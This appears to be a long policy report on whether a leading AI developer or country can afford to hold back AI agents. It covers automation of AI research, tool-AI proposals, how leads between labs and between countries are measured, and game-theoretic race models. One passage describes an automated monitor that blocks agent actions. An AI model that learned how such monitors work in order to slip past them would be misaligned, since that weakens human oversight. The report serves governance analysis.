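Anthropic measures how much of its research AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported in September that the company's R&D Automation Index rates tasks from level 0, where AI has no part, to level 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision. In August, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at level 3 or above for more than 90%. It had not reached level 5 in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says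 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

The 26% is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If that work had once taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help at lower levels would add to that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Since this is again a comparison with no AI, the agent advantage for Anthropic's research as a whole was also below two, provided that using Claude only as a tool would not have slowed the work.

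Estimates of this kind could easily be wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the case Anthropic made in February, before its most capable models arrived. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that staff surveys about such matters are hard to calibrate, and that research could speed up substantially well before AI automates all of it.

Independent researchers have tested what agents can do without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers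 would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both spent less than half of their credit. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

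Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result may not hold for long. Still, it helps show where agents have an advantage. Anthropic notes that in one test, AI systems reproduced about a fifth of the published results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Rerunning someone's experiment and building the software for a new one are engineering, and a leader that makes a person approve each step of such work gives up a lot of speed. But it loses little by having people decide whether an experiment is worth running, as long as agents do that badly.

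### Three ways to rely on tools

All these studies measure agents at work in organisations designed around people. Some researchers have asked how to design the work, or the AI, so that tools supply most of the value.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each do a bounded job with limited time and resources, instead of one system that can do everything. Together they could cover any task, including developing new services. If a city wanted a new water supply, several systems could propose designs, others could search those designs for flaws, and people would choose one before construction began. AI research would speed up as services took over more of it, without any single system needing its own goals in the wider world. People would decide which services to develop and which results to use.

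Critics object that every handover between services takes time, and that one system able to plan, act and correct itself would avoid this delay. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found in software give this objection some support. Drexler replied that oversight doesn't have to slow the underlying research, because improving an algorithm has little direct effect on the world. That work can run with few approvals while people concentrate on applications. This is a good answer on speed, but it allows agents in research. A service that runs experiments for days without approval of each one is an agent by the definition used here, however narrow its job. A leader that followed Drexler would keep most of its research speed because it would restrain agents in its products but not in its laboratory.

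Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build, is closer to a pure tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a system with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by weighing what each theory predicts:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given that theory).

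Suppose two theories describe how a protein folds, and the data make the first 70% likely and the second 30%. A molecule has a 90% chance of binding to the protein under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second. The system would put the overall chance of binding at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. It has no aim beyond answering accurately. People choose the questions, run the experiments and decide what to do with the answers. Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea, also wants to use such a system to guard agents by blocking any action it rates as too likely to cause harm.

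Someone could turn the system into an agent by adding Tallinn's main loop. The 2025 paper acknowledges this risk and calls for technical and legal safeguards against it. The risk is less serious for a leader deciding about its own conduct, since it can leave the loop out. Having people run the experiments would still put the leader at some disadvantage. The system can recover part of what a self-directed agent would gain by recommending the experiments likely to teach it most, and when an experiment takes weeks, waiting an hour for human approval adds little delay. However, the paper was a research plan, with no working system whose output could be compared with an agent's.

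Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, drew the line differently. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, which he calls tool AI. A self-driving car, which this report would class as an agent, counts as tool AI because it is autonomous and skilled but can do only one job. Under his proposal, people would stay in charge because nobody would be allowed to build a system that could replace them in every role.

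Aguirre would enforce this with legal limits on computing power, 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it, and with strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties. Critics could object that companies already sell general models that act, and that better algorithms will achieve more within any fixed limit. Aguirre replies that governments can control advanced chips because they are expensive and traceable, and that liability would apply to the dangerous combination however little computing it used. Those measures depend on governments, but a single leader can adopt Aguirre's line without waiting for them. It may also require the leader to give up the least of the three, since it permits narrow agents in the jobs where requiring human approval is the biggest disadvantage.

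### The cost in different fields

By Amdahl's law, removing the human steps from a job done with a tool makes it at most about 1.1 times as fast if those steps take up 10% of the total time, and at most 5 times as fast if they take up 80%. That share varies widely from field to field.

A leader that keeps to tools gives up little in drug discovery. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) describes a company experiment in which Claude, working autonomously, designed molecules that attached to 14 of 15 target proteins. Turning a molecule that binds into a medicine still takes years of laboratory work and clinical trials, so if an expert spent a week approving the design steps, that would add little to the total time. The leader gives up more in mathematics, where the proof is the product, because when a program can check the proof, people have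 little to do except choose the problem.

Customer service is at the other extreme. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that support staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour when an AI suggested replies, but their time was still the main cost of every conversation. An agent that settles a routine refund without staff removes nearly all of that cost.

Cyber defence has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic checks its own agents with an automated monitor. Raj reports that the monitor examines every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Of the more than a billion agent decisions from August that the company analysed, the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. If people had reviewed each decision for ten seconds, the work would have required over 17,000 full-time staff that month. Defenders who must have a person approve each response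 would face similar volumes, and attackers would keep acting while the defenders waited for approval.

None of these studies measured the advantage of agents over tools in mathematics, customer service or cyber defence, so the ratings below for those fields are based on how the work is organised.

| Field | Steps that wait for a person when AI is only a tool | Share of the time | Cost of restraint |
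|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Choosing the problem; checking the proof if no program can | Small with automatic checking, otherwise large | Low where programs check proofs |
| Drug discovery | Choosing molecules and approving tests | Small beside laboratory work and trials | Low, until agents can run the laboratory as well |
| Software | Directing, reviewing and releasing changes | Large, though agents still leave some of it | Moderate: roughly a fifth more releases with agents, and rising if they take over the later steps |
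| Customer service | Reading and sending every reply | Large | High, unless the leader allows narrow agents |
| AI research | Approving engineering steps; choosing and judging experiments | Large | Moderate: less than a doubling of speed at Anthropic in August 2026, and more once agents' judgement improves |
| Cyber defence | Approving every response | Large during an attack, smaller in planned repairs | High wherever attacks move faster than people can approve a response |

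## Measuring how far ahead a leader is

The hypothetical leader in the earlier sections had a rival exactly one or two years behind, but real leads are seldom stated as a length of time. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measures the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage of performance. Its *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put it at around 3%. A leader can't work out from either figure how long it can wait. A model that scores 3% lower could be two weeks behind or a year behind, depending on how hard the last 3% is to gain and how fast the leaders are improving. A lead measured in months is more useful, because a leader can compare it with the length of a proposed delay.

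### From scores to months

Measuring a lead starts with choosing a capability. A leader considering withholding agents should care most about how well rival models complete long tasks without help, and may care about one field, such as hacking, more than the rest. The lead is the time between when the leader first reached a given level of that capability and when the follower did.

The usual measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, set its arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low and still be very capable in its own field.

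Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a worked example. It came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. In Epoch AI's table of dated scores, the first model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, so the lead was 133 days, or 4.4 months.

If the dates are missing, the speed of progress can stand in for them:

lead in months = 12 × (difference in points) / (points the frontier gains in a year).

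The frontier is the best score so far, and since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. When Kimi K3 came out, the best score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The difference of 5.2 points also comes to 4.4 months. The same lead in points represents less time when scores are rising faster. For example, a hypothetical leader at 167 and runner-up at 165 would be 12 × 2/14 = 1.7 months apart at the current rate, but four months apart at the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for models without step-by-step reasoning.

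The two methods won't always agree this well, and both are affected by error in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. OpenAI's models first passed the bottom of that range seven months before Kimi K3 appeared, and the top less than three months before. This puts Kimi K3's lag at roughly three to seven months, without accounting for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

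The gap also depends on the day it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared dates in this way on another index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older. That was the gap on the day GLM-5.2 came out, and it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. The most advanced model on that index was also 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2, so the 3.4 months describe how old GLM-5.2's abilities were, not how long its makers would need to match the leader's newest model.

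The last step is a correction for models that nobody outside can use. Public dates show when a company released a model, and it may have had the model for months by then. The corrected figure is

true lead = public lead + (months the leader holds models back) − (months the follower does).

Suppose a follower releases a comparable model seven months after the leader. If the leader usually keeps a model to itself for three months before release and the follower for one, the true lead is nine months. Outsiders rarely know either holding time. Ignoring them causes a tolerable error if the public lead is much longer than both, but if two companies release a month apart, correcting for them can reverse the order.

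### The leading companies

The gaps between the leading companies are small and don't last. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and that the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

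Those figures count models rather than developers, which makes the contest look slightly closer than it was. In Epoch AI's table, eight of the 17 changes at the top were OpenAI replacing its own model. OpenAI led for three periods of six to seven months each, separated by Google leads of 16 and then 23 days. Anthropic ended the last of these periods in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 0.8 points more than OpenAI's best model. That gap is equivalent to about three weeks of progress and is far smaller than the error in either score.

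A developer can stay on top for a long time with only a short lead, and it can quickly lose a lead that looks long. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the model scored 161.7 in Epoch AI's table. The best model from any other company, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, that put OpenAI five months ahead. Measured from when OpenAI first passed 155.9, in early February, its lead was two and a half months. Anthropic overtook it 47 days after the release. Both estimates overstated how long OpenAI would stay ahead, partly because of an unreleased model that has no score in the table. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement in April that selected partners were already using this model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find software flaws.

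The order has kept changing since. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published a new version of its own index with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Within about a month, a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place and lost it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65.

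### Open-weight and Chinese models

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models matter to a leader because neither the developer nor an agreement between companies can withdraw them once they are released. The strongest ones are now mostly Chinese, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

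Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. They measured the gap every day from 1 January to 28 May, because measuring only on release days would make it look smaller. For each day, they took the best open model and found the last date when the frontier was not clearly better. To decide what counted as clearly better, they re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled test results. They considered an open model to have caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials.

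That test is generous to the follower. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore the time after which an open model *might* have caught up. A cautious leader would plan around that figure, but six or seven months is a better estimate of how far behind the followers are.

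Kimi K3 came out seven weeks after that study, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) conveys the reaction. The 4.4-month figure worked out above doesn't support that headline, and hacking tests support it even less. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, in which Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model at attacking software but was far behind the leading American models.

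Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured that lag for two earlier Chinese models in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

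The long attack is closer to what an agent does, so seven months is probably the better guide to a lead in agents. However, AISI gives that result less weight because it rests on fewer tests and doesn't show whether a model failed for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI also cautioned that the leaders had made unusually large jumps in April, which the open models had yet to match. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, which suggests that the open models still hadn't caught up.

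Epoch AI finds that China's models, including closed ones, have lagged American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and every frontier model in that period was American. In the newest reports, the gap is growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) suggests it could reach nine months as the United States cuts off access to rented chips in other Asian countries and American companies make their models harder to copy. That forecast is based on press reports and is less careful than Epoch's estimate.

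| Who is ahead of whom | Capability | Lead | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | General | Under 1 month, within the error | June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed models over Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 months (range 3 to 7) | July 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
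| Closed models over GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks | July 2026 | AISI |
| Closed models over GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Autumn 2026 | Barry |
| United States over China | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |

### Why the measures disagree

In October 2026 the gap China Daily reported was the smallest on record, while Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader had just widened from 3 points to 12. The models had hardly changed, but Artificial Analysis had moved 60% of its index to tests with private questions or withheld answers and replaced several of the tests. Developers can tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or by letting the questions slip into its training data, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models*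 compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores.

The 12-point gap also understates how far open models trailed, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that scored 46. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report on the new index, notes that the best models anyone could download scored 32, which put them 26 points behind the leader. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model, including the American ones, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working through a computer's command line. On a set of scientific tasks in the same kind of environment, it scored 34% against GPT-6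 Astra's 63%. An average lead of seven months can include areas where the leader has no lead, and a leader that withholds agents would face competition there first.

Even a fair test compares models at their best, but customers often buy something cheaper. ITHome reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost of a task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro at full effort. AISI found that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For a leader worried about losing customers, the relevant lead is in work done per dollar, which may be much shorter than the lead in the best score. Axios similarly argued that Kimi K3 doesn't have to be the best model to take business away, because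 it is near the frontier, costs 40% less and can run on a company's own machines.

Computing power suggests a much longer lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has grown with computing power in the past, it calculated that this should produce a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. By that rule, a fourfold advantage should produce the gap of about six and a half months between today's models.

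The think tank attributes the missing half to *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the exact split is thin. It adds other ways of following closely, such as buying last year's training materials at a fraction of the price, hearing about methods that work, and theft. It thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of them. Following closely doesn't always require wrongdoing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information.

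Because competitors can copy a leader's models, the measured lead depends on the leader's own behaviour. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, and some of China's leading laboratories deny relying on it. Anthropic also reports that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. ChinaTalk points out that a coding agent's actions stay visible to the customer whose files it edits, so competitors can learn from those even when the reasoning is hidden. Theft of a model's parameters could erase a capability lead overnight. The leader would still have its advantage in chips, but that advantage would take months to matter again.

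Other supposed advantages are weak evidence of a lead for either country. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reviews several that people cite as signs that China is catching up. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of the advanced chips they need to use it.

The American lead over China is probably longer than it looks, because some models are unreleased. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Its author therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch's estimate of seven. This adjustment doesn't show that any one American company leads the others, since each may have stronger models it hasn't released.

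### Whether anyone is far enough ahead

No public measure shows any developer with the one-year lead that the argument for restraint started from. The best company is typically ahead by weeks, and the one clear exception, OpenAI's apparent five-month lead in April 2026, ended in less than seven weeks. A company could have a longer lead in secret, but to be sure of it, the company would have to know what its rivals were also keeping secret. Because today's rivals are much closer than those in the earlier illustration, a company that was the only one to withhold its agents should expect to lose a larger part of its business.

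The United States comes closer to having a secure lead. A reasonable estimate puts it nine months ahead of China, including two months for unreleased models. Adding the same two months to the highest recent forecast gives eleven. That lead may be secure for the next quarter, but it isn't secure for the next two years. Several competing firms hold it, so the government could use it only by restraining all of them together. American officials and experts also haven't settled how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

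## Estimating how long a lead lasts without agents

The lead a developer or state needs depends on how long it wants to hold back agents and how fast its rivals gain on it during that time. A short formula relates these three quantities. It is a simplified illustration, not a published result, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

Suppose that a leader is L months ahead, counted in months of progress at today's pace. It gives up agents and advances at pace g, while rivals who use agents advance at pace r. A pace of 1 is today's pace, and a pace of 1.5 means eighteen months' progress in a year. The lead shrinks by r − g every month, so it lasts

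T = L / (r − g) months

if r is greater than g. Otherwise it doesn't shrink. The table applies this to a lead of six months.

| Situation | g | r | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain a lot from agents | 1 | 1.5 | 12 months |
| Rivals gain a little from agents | 1 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| Rivals' agents improve after six months | 1 | 1.2, then 1.6 | 14 months |
| The leader uses agents for its own research but sells only tools | 1.5 | 1.5 | It doesn't shrink |
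| Rivals are too weak to use agents well for the first six months | 1 | 1, then 1.5 | 18 months |

In the third row, the leader loses 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 months of its lead over the first six months. The remaining 4.8 months then shrink by 0.6 a month, so the lead lasts another eight months.

The answer is very sensitive to r and g. If the leader expects r to be 1.2 but it is actually 1.5, the leader has 12 months instead of 30. An error in the lead itself matters less. With r at 1.5, a leader that is five months ahead rather than six has 10 months instead of 12.

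In the fourth row, the leader keeps pace because its researchers work with the same kind of agents as its rivals' researchers. It still loses customers who want agents, and its rivals have a new reason to distrust it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow down but can see each other's progress only after products come out. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. A leader that uses its best agents only internally also keeps its progress hidden, so its rivals may not believe that it is holding back.

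The last row describes agents that become useful for research only at the level the leader has just reached. A rival six months behind needs six months to reach that level, and only then starts catching up. The lead therefore helps the leader in two ways, by delaying when the rival starts catching up and by leaving it a gap to close. That delay disappears if a weak rival can rent good agents from another company or download them.

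T is the time until the lead is gone, but a prudent leader would act sooner. Suppose it wants to keep two months of its lead and needs three months to deploy its agents. In the first row, it would have to decide to deploy them after five months, while it was still three and a half months ahead.

### Copying, theft and lost revenue

The formula treats each pace as fixed, but a follower far behind has more to copy than one close behind. If copying closes the remaining gap at a rate k per month, on top of the difference in pace, the lead lasts

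T = (1/k) × ln(1 + kL/(r − g)) months.

With k at 0.1, the 12 months in the first row fall to about eight. A follower that depends on copying has less to copy as it approaches a leader that has slowed down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI, and its followers accordingly erase a lead faster when they rely little on diffusion, the spread of knowledge from one developer to another. If two followers are now moving at the same speed, the one that does its own research is the greater threat to the lead.

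*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even a decisive lead in AI may be temporary, because others can copy, steal or rediscover a capability, whereas an army can hold the territory it has captured. If thieves have a 3% chance each month of taking the leader's best model, they have a 31% chance of taking it within a year.

Lost revenue works more slowly, by lowering g. A leader that sells only advice earns less, buys fewer chips and runs fewer experiments. If its pace drops to 0.8 after six months while rivals continue at 1.5, the lead lasts a little over 10 months instead of 12.

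### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of how many precautions the leader in an AI race can take and still win. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Giving up agents is a precaution in this sense if agents are both faster and riskier than tools.

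A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams adjust their safety until none can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the top team is ahead of the second by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so a win is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford

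s = Δ/e,

or complete safety once Δ is at least as large as e.

With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A margin of 0.5 would allow complete safety. If enmity were 1, the leader would need a margin of 1 for complete safety, equal to the most a rival could gain by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know, and found that giving teams more information can increase the danger. The figures below come from putting example values into their formulas. When μ is 2, a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

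| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team chooses its precautions for an average race when it knows nothing, but cuts them when it knows a rival is right behind it. Adding teams also makes close finishes more common. In the third row, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

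Later work is more favourable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares the same three situations in a race for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals may drop their precautions if the race is close, or compete less if they are far apart. The paper finds public information less risky than private information in most cases. A leader that is far ahead benefits when its rivals compete less, so it has a reason to let them see how long its lead is.

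### When a lead fails to produce caution

In the 2013 model with public information, a longer lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a longer lead can make the leader less safe when the follower is desperate. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and the same chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or use any version of the technology up to its own level. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing gives a payoff of −e, and winning gives a payoff of 0.

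A more capable version is more likely to win, and a state that has reached level 3 can use the technology without risk. Below that level, a state that uses its most advanced version runs a risk δ<sub>0</sub> of disaster, while using a version one level lower carries a smaller risk δ<sub>1</sub>. A state at level 2 can therefore use the level 1 version fairly safely. A laggard at level 1 has only that version and understands it badly, so it runs the risk δ<sub>0</sub>.

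When δ<sub>1</sub> is small, δ<sub>0</sub> is moderate and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough, the safest outcome depends on e × p. Here p is the simpler version's performance, measured as the chance that one use of it settles the contest.

- If e × p is no more than 2δ<sub>1</sub>, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and nobody causes a disaster.
- Above that, up to a second threshold, the laggard still waits because it has too little to gain. A race with a clear leader is then safer than a tie.
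- Above the second threshold, the laggard gambles. A clear lead is then more dangerous than a tie.

If δ<sub>1</sub> is 1% and enmity is 0.5, for example, both states wait only while p is 4% or less.

Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind accepts defeat, and two who are level can each hope to win honestly, but one slightly behind may be able to win only by taking a shortcut. The leader may respond by taking greater risks, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. According to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger comes from highly adversarial competitors and a laggard close to the leader in capability.

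A rival with last year's model could be in that position if the model works well enough as an agent. The leader might then hold back its own agents and still face the accident it was trying to avoid, because somebody else's agents caused it. Making agents safer does not necessarily help, because it can persuade cautious states to use them. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most advanced version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader also waits while it is ahead. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use their most advanced versions. A leader that publishes its safety research might likewise encourage its rivals to use agents, which would increase the overall danger unless the safety improvement is large enough to outweigh the extra use.

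The states in this model learn at the same speed whatever they do, so the model cannot show a leader falling behind because it held back. Its results hold with more than two competitors, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

A leader can also offer its rivals something in return for waiting. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When technological supremacy is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of lead. The size of the lead therefore affects what the leader can negotiate as well as how long it can hold out alone.

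### The size of lead that restraint needs

*Racing to the Precipice* and the formula for T lead to a similar rule, that a leader can hold back if its lead exceeds what a rival would gain by not holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports the same rule with different mathematics. In its model, two countries each choose between a moratorium and a race, and the chance of victory depends on the frontrunner's lead Δ and a measure of uncertainty σ. A country that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 1 − s in lead, where s is the safety it keeps. The paper sets s at 0.85, so the gain is 0.15.

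If only the rival races, the frontrunner's chance of winning works out as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(Δ − 0.15)/σ</sup>),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The frontrunner is still the favourite if its lead is more than 0.15. With σ at 0.1, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 has a 95% chance if both countries pause and 82% if it pauses alone. With a lead of 0.15, its chance falls from 82% to 50%.

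In months, a rival's gain from using agents over a period T is (r − g) × T. Combining this with the enmity of the 2013 model, where e again runs from 0 to 1, gives a rough requirement for the lead:

L ≥ e × (r − g) × T.

Suppose a leader wants to hold back for two years while its rivals advance 1.5 times as fast as it does. The rivals would gain 12 months. If they see the leader's victory as being as bad as a disaster, the leader needs a 12-month lead. If they see it as half as bad, six months might be enough, because catching up would require them to take risks that winning wouldn't justify. The United States' estimated nine-month lead over China would be enough in the second case but not in the first. A company three weeks ahead could hold back for about six weeks against rivals who see its victory as being as bad as a disaster.

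Low enmity shortens the lead required only if the rivals also believe that agents are dangerous. A rival that sees no danger in them expects to lose nothing by trying to overtake, however little it dislikes the leader, so the leader needs the full 12 months. The models show which quantities a leader has to estimate, but none of them gives values of r, g or e for today's developers. Stafford and colleagues also warn that a lead just short of the requirement can be more dangerous than a tie.

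### From a head start to lasting dominance

Leads do not always shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) grows by itself. AGI here means AI that can replace people in any kind of work. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows so fast that the follower cannot close the gap, whatever it does.

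The model follows two blocs of countries and three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in the quality of their AI, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in the machines available to run it. After an initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in technology gap = λ<sub>x</sub> × technology gap + β × deployment gap
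- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ<sub>z</sub> × deployment gap, less a penalty if hardware is short
- change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λ<sub>h</sub> × hardware gap

The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower. A gap closes by itself when λ is negative, and at −0.14 it halves in five years. When hardware is short, the technology improves only through the deployment that the hardware can support. Sytsma took the ranges from past technologies where possible and otherwise made them deliberately wide.

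| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>x</sub> | Whether the technology gap closes through copying or feeds on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ<sub>z</sub> | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ<sub>h</sub> | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
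| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | Output of AI relative to human labour | 1 to 16 times |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Initial yearly advantage in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| Duration | Length of the head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

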